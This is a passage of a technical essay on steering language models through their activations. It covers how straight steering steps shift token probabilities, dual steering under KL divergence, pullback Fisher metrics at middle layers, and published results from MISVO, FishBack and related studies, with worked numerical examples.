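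If a better direction might always exist, however, no experiment can count against the hypothesis, as Lee and colleagues complained. Defenders can avoid this problem by specifying in advance how to compute the vector and at which layer it should work. But by replying that a better direction may exist, they also give up the premise they meant to protect, because they accept that the direction that changes a concept may differ from the one that detects it. The evidence from these three models suggests that someone who has a probe and wants to steer should use the labelled examples to compute the mean difference on text that matches the prompts, then compare the two vectors at equal KL divergence.

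## What a straight step does to word probabilities at the last layer

The last layer is the easiest place to check the second premise, that a straight step shifts probabilities selectively, because only the unembedding and the softmax lie between the final hidden state and the output. Adding αw to that state changes the logit of each token y from h·u(y) to

h·u(y) + α w·u(y).

Every logit moves at its own constant rate, w·u(y). As the first section noted, log-odds then change linearly with α but probabilities do not. For the probabilities, differentiating the softmax gives

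dp(y)/dα = p(y) × [w·u(y) − m], where m is the average of w·u over the current output distribution.

A token gains probability only while its logit's rate of change is above the probability-weighted average across all tokens. That average rises as the tokens with the fastest-growing logits gain probability, so a token can gain probability at first and then lose it, even while its logit rises steadily.

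### A successful step that mostly produces "friend"

Suppose a model has to continue "He is my" and can choose only from "father", "mother" and "friend". Their logits are 2, 0 and 0. Each unit of step along a direction meant to change male words to female ones raises these logits by 0, 1 and 1.5.

| Strength α | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | Share of "mother" within the father–mother pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
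| 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The log-odds of "mother" against "father" rise from −2 to 2 in equal steps, and the share of "mother" within the pair rises from 0.12 to 0.88. But the probability of "mother" itself peaks at about 0.21, near α = 1.8, and is almost back to its starting value by α = 4, where the model writes "friend" 87% of the time. An experimenter who compared only "mother" and "father" would miss this and call the steering a success.

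A straight step makes a neutral word more likely relative to the target word whenever the neutral word has a larger dot product with the steering direction. Comparing more pairs of logits doesn't reliably reveal this problem. Park and colleagues' work on the information geometry of softmax raises it as an objection to the earlier causal inner product, which is meant to change the logit difference between "king" and "queen" while leaving the difference between "king" and "King" alone. A step can do both while the probabilities of all three words collapse, because the softmax also depends on the logits of other words.

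### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

Ordinary addition raises a probe's score by a given amount with the smallest Euclidean change to the hidden state. Park and colleagues argue that two hidden states should instead count as close when they produce similar output distributions. KL divergence is one way to measure this, and it has a simple form for a softmax.

Let A(h) be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

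A(h) = log Σ exp(h·u(y)).

Then log p(y) = h·u(y) − A(h). Moving from h to h′ changes this log-probability by (h′ − h)·u(y) − A(h′) + A(h). The KL divergence is the average of that change under the old distribution, with the sign reversed:

KL(P‖P′) = A(h′) − A(h) − φ(h)·(h′ − h), where φ(h) = Σ p(y) u(y).

The vector φ(h) is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities. It is also the gradient of A, so the last two terms are the height at h′ of the tangent to A at h. The KL divergence is the gap between A and this tangent at h′, known as a Bregman divergence. It is never negative, because A is convex and so lies on or above its tangents.

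In the example, A rises by 3.90 as α goes from 0 to 4. The tangent rises by 1.07, which is 4 times the average rate at the start (0.266). The difference is 2.84 nats.

For a small step δ the tangent cancels the first-order change in A, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the current distribution.

H is the Fisher information of the softmax. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) that δᵀHδ equals the variance of the logit shifts that the step causes, weighted by the current probabilities. A step that raises every logit by the same amount therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, however long it is. A short step can change them a lot if it shifts the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts. In the example, the variance of the rates 0, 1 and 1.5 is 0.275 at the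 start. At α = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.00138 nats and the true value is 0.00141, while at α = 4 the approximation gives 2.20 and the true value is 2.84.

### Two kinds of straight line

A hidden state h and its average unembedding vector φ(h), which Park and colleagues call the primal and dual coordinates, describe the same output distribution. Each determines the other as long as no direction in hidden-state space leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A straight path in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so there are two natural paths from one context to another.

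Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another context swaps the two cities. Averaging the hidden states multiplies each token's two probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, "Paris" and "Berlin" each get √(0.80 × 0.01), or about 0.09, and "the" stays at 0.19. Rescaling gives each city 0.24 and "the" 0.52, up from 0.19 in both contexts. Averaging the dual coordinates instead gives the plain average of the two distributions, with 0.405 for each city and 0.19 for "the".

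Park and colleagues found both patterns in real models. Words such as "the" and "called" became more likely halfway along the primal line between a context completed by "Paris" and one completed by "Berlin". In an image-matching model, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog, while the dual midpoint spread probability over the pictures that matched either caption.

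The primal and dual midpoints differ because they use opposite orders of the distributions in the KL divergence. The primal midpoint M minimises the average of KL(M‖P₀) and KL(M‖P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the endpoint distributions. This heavily penalises giving probability to a token that is very unlikely under either endpoint, so only tokens that suit both contexts get high probability. The dual midpoint minimises the average of KL(P₀‖M) and KL(P₁‖M), which is large when M gives very little probability to a token that is likely under either endpoint. M therefore has to give probability to the likely tokens from both.

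Park and colleagues describe the dual path as a linear mixture of the endpoint distributions. This description is exact in the three-token example. In a language model with a few thousand hidden coordinates and a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens, no hidden state can produce most of these mixtures. The dual path then gives the closest distribution the model can produce.

Adding a steering vector moves the representation along a primal line, which may explain why neutral words can gain so much probability partway between two contexts. For example, "friend" fits both a context that calls for male words and one that calls for female words.

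### Dual steering

The alternative that Park and colleagues propose starts from a probe w and a target score c. Of all the hidden states with w·h = c, which form a flat surface called a hyperplane, it looks for the one whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original output:

minimise KL(P₀‖P) over all h with w·h = c.

If the KL divergence were replaced by Euclidean distance, the answer would be ordinary addition. With KL, the Bregman formula gives the answer in a line. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the new state is φ(h) − φ(h₀), where h₀ is the original state. At the minimum, no movement within the hyperplane can lower the divergence, so the gradient must point at right angles to the hyperplane, which is along w. Therefore

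φ(h) = φ(h₀) + t w for some number t.

The probe is still added, but to the dual coordinate φ. This is also consistent with the previous section's distinction between probes and displacements, because φ is built from unembedding vectors and transforms as a probe does when the coordinates change.

In the three-word example, let the unembedding vectors be (0, 2) for "father", (1, 2) for "mother" and (1.5, 3) for "friend", with h₀ = (−2, 1) and w = (1, 0), which gives the logits and rates above. The second dual coordinate is then 2 plus the probability of "friend". Dual steering adds a multiple of w to the dual coordinates, which changes only the first one, so it can't change the probability of "friend".

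Both methods can bring the share of "mother" within the pair to 0.88:

| Method | Displacement of h | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | KL from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | (4, 0) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 2.84 nats |
| Dual steering | (4, −4) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.36 nats |

Dual steering, the second method, follows a curved path through hidden-state space. When "father" and "mother" are equally likely, it has reached (0, −1.43). The straight line between its endpoints passes through (0, −1) instead, where the probability of "friend" would have risen from 0.11 to 0.16. So even when a fixed vector leads to the right endpoint, applying half of it can disturb a neutral word.

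### What the guarantee assumes

So far the argument shows only that dual steering minimises the total change in the output for a given probe score. Park and colleagues need two assumptions to show that it also minimises the unwanted part of that change.

The first assumption is that the probe is right for every possible hidden state. The logistic function of w·h plus a constant must always give the true probability of the concept, so states with the same w·h express the concept equally. The second assumption is that the output distribution factorises. The vocabulary contains pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", and neutral tokens such as "friend". One distribution gives the probability of each pair and each neutral token. A separate male–female split, the same for every pair, divides a pair's probability between its two members.

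Under factorisation the KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(P₀‖P) = (original probability of all the pairs) × KL(old split‖new split) + off-target KL.

The off-target KL measures how much the step changes the probabilities of each pair and each neutral token, ignoring how probability is split within a pair. On one hyperplane, the new split and the original probability of the pairs are fixed. Only the off-target KL can still vary, so minimising the total KL minimises it too. In the example, changing the split contributes 1.36 nats under either method. Dual steering adds no off-target change, while ordinary addition adds 1.48 nats.

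Among output distributions with a given average value of w·u(y), ordinary addition produces the one with the smallest divergence in the opposite order, KL(P‖P₀). The contribution from changing the split is now weighted by the probability of the pairs *after* the step, so moving probability out of the pairs is one way to reduce the total. In the example, their combined probability falls from 0.89 to 0.13.

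The two assumptions are strict. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for earlier layers, proves that the factorisation holds exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds between their two words. The log-odds are h·(u(mother) − u(father)) for one pair and h·(u(aunt) − u(uncle)) for another. If a single probe gives the right log-odds for every h, both differences must equal that probe. In real models, these differences are at best roughly parallel.

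Park and colleagues tested the assumption about the probe and found that it failed. At the same probe score, dual-steered states usually expressed the concept less strongly than natural contexts did. They note that the two methods differ even without factorisation, but the proof that off-target change is minimal no longer applies, so experiments have to show whether dual steering helps.

### When the model is already certain

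A step in the dual coordinates is also limited in size, because an average of unembedding vectors can't lie outside the region those vectors enclose. In the three-word example, that region is a triangle, and the first dual coordinate can rise by at most 0.79, the original probability of "father", before the path hits an edge. No hidden state has dual coordinates beyond that edge.

Language models often start close to such an edge. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix H shows almost no variation between male and female words. A small step in dual coordinates requires solving Hδ = εw for the displacement δ, which may have no solution.

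Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, which makes it invertible, and proceed by short steps:

1. Compute H from the current output distribution.
2. Solve (H + rI)v = w, with r = 0.005 in the experiments.
3. Move h a fixed distance along v.
4. Repeat until the concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

If w lies entirely in directions where H is zero, the solution is v = w/r, which points along w. Dual steering then begins as ordinary addition and differs only once the female words have some probability. In the experiments, the movement of the dual coordinate was poorly aligned with w at first, then better aligned, then less aligned again as the path approached another edge.

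Computing H over the full vocabulary of 262,000 tokens at every step would be slow, so the implementation uses the 20,000 most likely tokens and an iterative solver that never builds the matrix. This still takes much more computation than adding a stored vector, and it must be repeated for every context.

### Tests on verbs and pictures

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images through a softmax. For Gemma, they used over 300 token pairs covering concepts such as plain verb to third person ("maintain" to "maintains") and English to French. They took contexts from ordinary web text and kept only those where the three most likely tokens belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

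They steered along two directions, the mean difference of the hidden states and the mean difference of the dual coordinates, and applied each by ordinary addition and by dual steering. Comparing the methods at the same target-concept probability prevents one from looking gentler merely because it did less. They measured off-target change in three ways:

- the total probability of all the concept's pairs, which should stay constant;
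- the off-target KL defined above;
- the change in the ranking of pairs and neutral tokens, with more weight on those that were likely to begin with.

Dual steering did better than ordinary addition on all three. In one context, "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary addition towards third-person verbs gave much of the probability to the word "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When ordinary addition moved the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat towards dog, the top match partway through was a picture containing both animals. That picture counts as neutral because it has no counterpart with the animals swapped.

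Ordinary addition sometimes did well too, mostly along the mean difference of the hidden states. In those cases, the total probability of the pairs stayed nearly constant, and the off-target KL stayed low for several concepts. This is most likely when the pairs already hold nearly all the probability and the direction raises their logits more than those of neutral tokens. The choice of contexts made the first condition common, so these tests may overstate how well ordinary addition works. Even where the KL was low, the ranking of the off-target tokens could still change considerably.

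This supports using the mean difference from the previous section, at least for next-token changes with clear word pairs. The experiments don't cover sentiment or honesty, which have no clear set of word pairs, and they measure a single prediction, not a paragraph written under steering.

### Steering a whole response

Changes accumulate over a long response. A different first word changes the context for the second, and so on. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each position, each averaged over the text the *steered* model would have written up to that point.

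Entesari and colleagues use this quantity to limit the side effects of steering. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector v(t) to the final hidden state at each position t of the response and adjusts these vectors for one prompt at a time. An external scorer gives each finished response a reward. The method maximises

average reward − λ × ½ Σ v(t)ᵀF(t)v(t),

where F(t) is the Fisher information of the softmax at position t, averaged over responses from the unsteered model. The sum approximates the KL divergence over the whole response.

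Changing v(t) directly alters the next token, which changes the later contexts and therefore the divergences at later positions. The penalty's gradient omits this indirect effect. Entesari and colleagues prove that the effect is second order when all the vectors are small, because the later divergences grow with the square of the later vectors. The penalty's gradient therefore matches that of the true divergence to first order. The bound applies to a fixed response length and gives no guarantee for large vectors.

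If a small step v raises the reward by g·v, maximising g·v − ½λ vᵀFv gives v = F⁻¹g/λ. This is closely related to dual steering. The reward gradient g replaces the probe, and the same kind of covariance matrix, F, converts it into a displacement.

The method runs for 16 rounds of 16 responses or 32 rounds of 32, scoring the responses and updating the vectors in each round. Entesari and colleagues compared it with best-of-N, which draws the same number of responses from the unsteered model and returns the highest-scoring one, and with AISP, an earlier method that also steers the final hidden state. They used four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters.

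On 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, MISVO achieved a higher reward than best-of-N and AISP with three of four models. With the fourth, Llama-3-8B, MISVO scored 10.80, above best-of-N at 9.78 but below AISP at 11.07. On 120 programming problems, MISVO passed 73.9% of unit tests with the smallest model, compared with 70.3% for best-of-N, and 76.1% with Gemma, compared with 74.2% for AISP. With Llama, MISVO and best-of-N tied at 73.3%. The paper counts this tie among the six of seven settings where MISVO has the highest mean reward. The two programming gains, 3.6 and 1.9 points, are about as large as MISVO's variation across three random seeds, which had standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points.

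Another comparison, on 100 prompts with the smallest model, measured how much each method changed the output. The measure was KL divergence, summed over the positions of a response and computed on text from the unsteered model.

| Method | Best reward | KL from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 samples | 8.89 | not measured |
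| Direct penalty on KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

Responses are limited to 512 tokens, so 47.5 nats is at least about 0.1 nats per token. Best-of-256 stays much closer to the distribution it samples from. It makes any response at most 256 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the divergence is at most log 256, or 5.5 nats. The extra 0.7 points of reward therefore came with a much larger change in the output. Rewards had a standard deviation of about 3 across prompts, so the ranking of methods with similar rewards is uncertain.

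MISVO's results show that adding vectors to the final hidden state can raise a reward with less disturbance when the penalty measures their effect on the output. But MISVO finds new vectors for every prompt and position, so its success isn't evidence that any fixed direction represents a concept. On the preference prompts, the same reward model guided the steering and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its mistakes.

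### Whether a small KL divergence makes a change meaningful

One reason to use KL is that the coordinate problem from the previous section affects distances between hidden states but not the output distribution. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) cites Chentsov's theorem from statistics, under which Fisher information is the only measure of small distances between distributions, up to a choice of units, that stays the same under every transformation that preserves the statistical information. KL reproduces this measure for small steps.

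KL is useful for comparing steps that have the same effect on the target, as in the experiments on Gemma. The theorem doesn't make low KL a goal in itself, since a method can reach zero by doing nothing. In the comparison above, penalising the vectors' length gave by far the lowest KL but also the lowest reward, below that of simply sampling from the model.

The size of the off-target change also depends on how "off-target" is defined. Park and colleagues include the total probability of each pair, so their measure detects probability moving from "father" and "mother" to "friend". Wang and colleagues discard the concept's tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compute the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the step. In the three-word example, only "friend" remains, and its rescaled probability is one both before and after the step. Their measure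 therefore gives zero off-target change, while Park and colleagues' definition gives 1.48 nats for the same step. With a full vocabulary, Wang and colleagues' measure would detect changes among the neutral words, but it would still miss a shift that raised all their probabilities in proportion.

The probability of a rare event can change greatly even when the divergence is low. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales the others down proportionally, the KL divergence from the original is only about 0.01 nats. But if the same change occurs at each of 500 positions, the token will appear at least once in more than 99% of responses. For an insult or a dangerous instruction, that could be the most important effect of steering, yet it would barely show in an average over prompts. It is easier to detect in the sum over the whole response, about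 5 nats, which is a good reason to measure KL over sequences.

Rare tokens also limit what we can infer about a model's internal states from a small KL divergence. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no invertible linear map brings close together. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes this to tokens with extremely small probabilities, and shows that KL divergence does limit the difference in logits under an added assumption that bounds the models. These results compare separately constructed models, not one model before and after steering, but they are a reason not to assume that two hidden states encode the same information just because their outputs are similar.

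Finally, the smallest change isn't always the most natural one. Replacing "He is my" with "She is my" in a prompt may change the probability of "friend" as well as those of "father" and "mother", because people write about men and women differently. Dual steering is designed to avoid any such change, so it can pass the test of leaving unrelated predictions alone and still produce a distribution that no ordinary prompt would. The mismatch that Park and colleagues found between steered and natural contexts at the same probe score suggests that this may happen in practice. Checking would require comparing the steered output with the output for the rewritten prompt, as well as with the original output.

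## How a small step at a middle layer reaches the output

Most steering happens well before the last layer. The wedding vector entered GPT-2-XL at layer 6 of 48, so about forty more layers processed it before the unembedding. The third premise is that these layers pass the step on. They change it along the way, but for a small step we can calculate what it becomes and how far it moves the output.

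### What the later layers do to a step

Hold the prompt fixed and treat all the layers after the edit as one function f, which turns the hidden state h at the edited layer into the final hidden state f(h). A small displacement δh then changes the final state by

f(h + δh) − f(h) ≈ Jδh,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of f at h. Each column of J gives the movement of the final state per unit of movement in one coordinate of h.

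Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian has the form I + B. The identity matrix I carries the displacement forward unchanged, and B adds the layer's response to it. Multiplying these matrices over the remaining layers gives J.

Suppose h has two coordinates, x and y, and the one remaining layer has a single neuron. The neuron adds 3(x − 1) to y when x is above 1 and does nothing otherwise. On a prompt where x is 0.5, the step (0.1, 0) reaches the output unchanged. On a prompt where x is 2, it becomes (0.1, 0.3), which points mostly along y. If the neuron subtracted x − 1 from x instead, the step would disappear on the second prompt.

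Real models have thousands of smoother neurons in each layer. Attention adds more variation, because the prompt determines how heavily later layers weight each token's vector. J is therefore different for every prompt.

### Cheap and expensive directions

At the last layer, a small displacement Δ costs about ½ΔᵀHΔ in KL divergence, where H is the Fisher information of the softmax. Substituting Δ = Jδh gives the cost of a step at the earlier layer:

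KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ.

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric, because it expresses distances between output distributions in the coordinates of an earlier layer.

If H is the identity matrix in the one-neuron example, the step (0.1, 0) changes the output distribution by 0.005 nats on the prompt where the neuron is inactive and by 0.05 nats on the prompt where it is active. H also changes with the prompt. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, H is close to zero, so most small steps change the output distribution very little.

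The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½gs². If G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a step of 0.1 along the first coordinate gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats, compared with 0.005 for the same step along the second. If the eigenvalue is zero, the divergence is zero to second order. This can happen because the later layers cancel the step, or because it moves the logits of all the likely tokens by the same amount.

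Small differences in how much layers stretch each direction can build up over many layers. If each of 20 layers stretches one direction by 10% and leaves another unchanged, a step along the stretched direction ends up 6.7 times as long, and a measure of output change that grows with the square of that length rises about 45-fold.

A step that leaves one next-token prediction unchanged can still affect later tokens, because their attention reads the edited state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the model that its activations might contain an implanted thought, and added a vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it reported the thought.

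### Deriving the cheapest step

Let β be a probe that scores the concept at the final hidden state. A step δh at the earlier layer changes this score by β·Jδh, which equals q·δh with

q = Jᵀβ.

The score rises fastest, per unit of ordinary length, along q. The step that raises it by ρ with the least change in the output minimises ½δhᵀGδh subject to q·δh = ρ. As in the derivation of dual steering, the gradient of the cost, here Gδh, must be parallel to q at the minimum. If G has an inverse, this gives

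δh = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), at a cost of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q).

At the last layer J is the identity, and the formula becomes H⁻¹β, the small-step version of dual steering.

With G = diag(100, 1) again and q = (1, 1), the ordinary step along q that raises the score by 0.1 is (0.05, 0.05). It changes the output by 0.126 nats, nearly all of it from the first coordinate. The optimal step is about (0.001, 0.099). It changes the output by 0.005 nats, because almost all of the score increase comes from the second coordinate, which affects the output less. The ordinary step changes the output 25.5 times as much.

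Wang and colleagues prove that this ratio can't exceed (a + b)²/(4ab), where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. For eigenvalues of 1 and 100 the limit is 25.5, which q = (1, 1) reaches. With q = (1, 0), G⁻¹q is (0.01, 0), which points the same way as q, so both methods take the step (0.1, 0) and change the output by 0.5 nats. The correction makes no difference here because only the first coordinate, to which the output is more sensitive, changes the score. It helps when the concept can change through both directions that affect the output strongly and directions that affect it weakly.

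By the same formula, a vector can point far from the optimum and still work well. Suppose there is a third coordinate with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 and no effect on the score. The step (0.001, 0.099, 1) then has a cosine of only 0.1 with the optimal step, but its movement along the third coordinate adds just 0.00005 nats. A mean difference may contain a lot of such harmless movement, so its cosine with G⁻¹q is a poor guide to its side effects.

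In practice, many eigenvalues of G are close to zero, and inverting it would produce huge steps along directions in which only small steps leave the output nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues and Picozzi therefore both invert G + αI. A small α limits the steps along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, and a very large α gives back the ordinary step along q.

### Changing verb forms in three models

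Wang and colleagues built a method called FishBack on this formula. It recomputes the direction as it goes and takes up to 30 steps. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B with three concepts: changing a plain verb such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They chose contexts from web text by the same rule as Park and colleagues, so a few verb forms together held at least 70% of the probability in each context.

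Each method had to raise the new form's share of the verb pairs' probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each target, Wang and colleagues measured off-target divergence using their own definition, which covers only the tokens outside the pairs. It therefore misses any shift of probability to the pairs that reduces all the other tokens by the same proportion.

They first measured G. In GPT-2 Small, where they could compute it exactly, the largest eigenvalue was 50 to 95 million times the smallest. They also calculated an effective rank, which would be 768 if G weighted all directions in the model's hidden state equally. It was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. The ordinary dot product, which does weight all directions equally, is therefore a very poor approximation to G.

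The two larger models had effective ranks of 3 to 6, out of 4,096 coordinates. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 Small, because the approximation for the larger models kept only 50 directions, which capped their effective rank at 50. The choice of contexts probably also lowered the effective rank, because when a few tokens have most of the probability, only a few directions can shift their logits relative to one another.

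The table shows each alternative's off-target divergence as a multiple of FishBack's. The figures for the two 8-billion-parameter models cover only their early and middle layers.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| One pair of prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probes on attention heads (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
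| Trained edit (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Fitted affine edit (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack's procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

These are medians, and individual cases varied widely. In every model, the mean difference caused less off-target change than FishBack in about 30% of cases. That is a respectable result for a stored vector that takes almost no computation to apply, whereas FishBack on the larger models needs about 280 partial runs of the network per case before its first step.

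The row "without G" is the most informative for the theory because its ratios separate the metric's effect from the benefit of tailoring the direction to the prompt. This version also calculates q for each prompt and updates it along the way, but it steers directly along q. The gain of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small is modest compared with the theoretical limit, which is above ten million for eigenvalues that far apart. The limit assumes the least favourable q and an exact inverse, and the experiment had neither.

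Wang and colleagues also tested the last layer's H at earlier layers, without the Jacobian. This caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as using G in GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen. In Llama, too few cases reached all four targets to draw a conclusion. In both larger models, using H at the early and middle layers hardly changed the direction, whose cosine with q was about 0.95. So although H describes the softmax accurately, it is little use at a middle layer without the Jacobian.

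### Cases that drop out, and the deepest layers

A comparison includes a case only if both methods reached all four targets. In GPT-2 Small, the vector from one pair of prompts reached only 13% of targets at layer 3 and 15% at layer 6, so its ratio of 6.52 covers only the minority of cases where it worked. In Qwen, FishBack reached 68 to 75% of targets, and the version without G reached only 23 to 36%. The ratio of 2.45 for that version comes from 165 of 600 combinations of concept, context and layer. FishBack's advantage might have been larger in the excluded cases, but we can't tell from the remaining ones.

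In the larger models, the gain over steering without G was rarely significant at the deepest layers tested, about three-quarters of the way up. Wang and colleagues ran a separate test for each combination of concept and alternative method. In Llama, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 combinations at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16, and 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen, the count fell from 18 of 18 at layer 18 to 2 of 18 at layer 27. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite trend, and FishBack was better in all 18 combinations at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

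Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a flatter metric, which leaves less to correct. Their explanation fits Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue fell from 18,000 at layer 18 to 2,900 at layer 27. It doesn't explain the decline in Llama, where the ratio barely changed, from 4,000 at layer 16 to 3,900 at layer 24.

Part of the reason may be that FishBack takes only part of its step from the formula. To guarantee progress towards the target, it fixes the cosine between the step and q, at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and uses the formula only for the part perpendicular to q. In the diag(100, 1) example, the optimal direction has a cosine of 0.71 with q = (1, 1). Forcing the cosine to 0.5 pushes the step past the optimum, to about (−0.04, 0.14). This step changes the output by 0.076 nats, which is less than the 0.126 nats of the ordinary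 step but 15 times the minimum.

The median cosine between the formula's own direction and q rose from 0.71 at layer 8 to 0.82 at layer 24 in Llama, and from 0.68 to 0.87 in Qwen. The fixed value of 0.5 was therefore furthest from the formula's value at the layers where the gain disappeared. Running the unmodified direction at those layers would show whether this difference affects the gain.

The 8-billion-parameter results also depend on an approximation that keeps only the 1,000 most likely tokens and the 50 directions that change the output most, and calculates J only once, at the unedited state. Wang and colleagues found that recalculating J at every step made the results worse, which they attributed to estimation noise. All three concepts are verb forms, and it isn't clear that honesty or sentiment would show gains of the same size.

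### Predicting the cost in advance

Picozzi tested the formula more directly, by computing the predicted KL divergence, ½δhᵀGδh, before each edit and measuring the actual divergence after it. The 11 models tested came from six families, had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and were edited at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and steering objective, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constants in the formula.

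Calculus guarantees that the formula holds for small enough steps in any smooth network. More usefully, it also holds in several designs at step sizes large enough to measure.

A more demanding test compared the side effects of two steps with the same effect on the target, one along q and one along (G + αI)⁻¹q. Picozzi predicted the ratio of these side effects before steering. Across 3,515 measurements, the median measured ratio was 0.967 of the prediction. The prediction became less accurate with larger steps, and the measured ratio averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 of the predicted ratio at three increasing step sizes.

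The reductions in output change were much larger in this study than in FishBack's tests. When Picozzi recalculated both directions after every small step, the paths that used G accumulated about 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the paths along q. Several differences could account for this. Picozzi summed all the change in the output along the path, while Wang and colleagues measured only the off-target change at the end. Picozzi's target shifts were also small, at 0.05 to 0.4 nats of log-odds, and Picozzi used the damped formula without fixing its cosine with q. The baseline was again the raw direction q, so these factors don't show how much worse a mean difference would have been.

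The two studies partly agree about depth. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, Picozzi found the largest advantage at early-to-middle layers and a smaller one near the output. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger models but not in GPT-2 Small.

### What models share, and what depends on coordinates

A change of coordinates alters the distances between hidden states but not the distances between output distributions. Picozzi calls the geometry of the outputs identifiable because a model's predictions are enough to determine it. He proves that, under stated conditions, accurate predictors of the same language must converge on the same output geometry.

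One way to compare models is to measure the distances between their predictions for different prompts. Picozzi uses the Fisher–Rao distance,

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ √(P(y)Q(y)).

In the "king" and "queen" example, where the probabilities went from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the Fisher–Rao distance is 0.64. Half its square is 0.21, which is between the KL divergences in the two directions, 0.19 and 0.22.

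Picozzi calculated this distance between every pair of 200 Wikipedia passages in ten models and compared how the models ranked the pairs. The ten included transformers as well as state-space and recurrent models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for the output distances and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer hidden states.

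Picozzi also trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of synthetic languages with known probabilities. Switching the language reproduced more than 99% of the known squared difference between the two languages' geometries, while switching the architecture barely changed the geometry.

Models that predict the same text well should produce similar output distributions, whatever happens inside them, but this similarity is of limited help for steering. A transformer and a recurrent model could produce the same outputs and still have unrelated Jacobians from their middle layers to the output, so each would need its own steering vector for the same effect.

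G also depends on the coordinates. Under h′ = Ah it becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, so its inverse changes in the same way as Cov(u)⁻¹ in the causal inner product, and G⁻¹q transforms as a displacement should.

The damping term makes the steering direction depend partly on the choice of coordinates. Picozzi found that (G + αI)⁻¹q describes the same physical edit in new coordinates only if the identity matrix is transformed along with G. Using an untransformed identity matrix in the new coordinates changed the direction substantially. The steering experiments all use the identity in the model's original coordinates, so their results still depend somewhat on how training happened to arrange the hidden states. The eigenvalues of G in GPT-2 Small are so unequal that the choice of damping affects a great many directions.

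### One update for several prompts

A step calculated from J fits one prompt, but a steering vector is useful because it can be stored and reused. Picozzi looked for a reusable update by averaging. Each update came from four "donor" prompts, which supplied the desired change, and four reference prompts, on which the output should stay the same. The metric was the average of G over the reference prompts. Averaging G is correct because the average of ½δhᵀGδh over several prompts equals the same formula with the average G.

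Picozzi then added the update, unchanged, to eight new prompts. The tests used four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and had two objectives: to increase the model's preference for true statements and to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average change on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and step size. When both had the same effect on the donor prompts, the update affected the reference texts about 3 to 6 times less than an update calculated without G.

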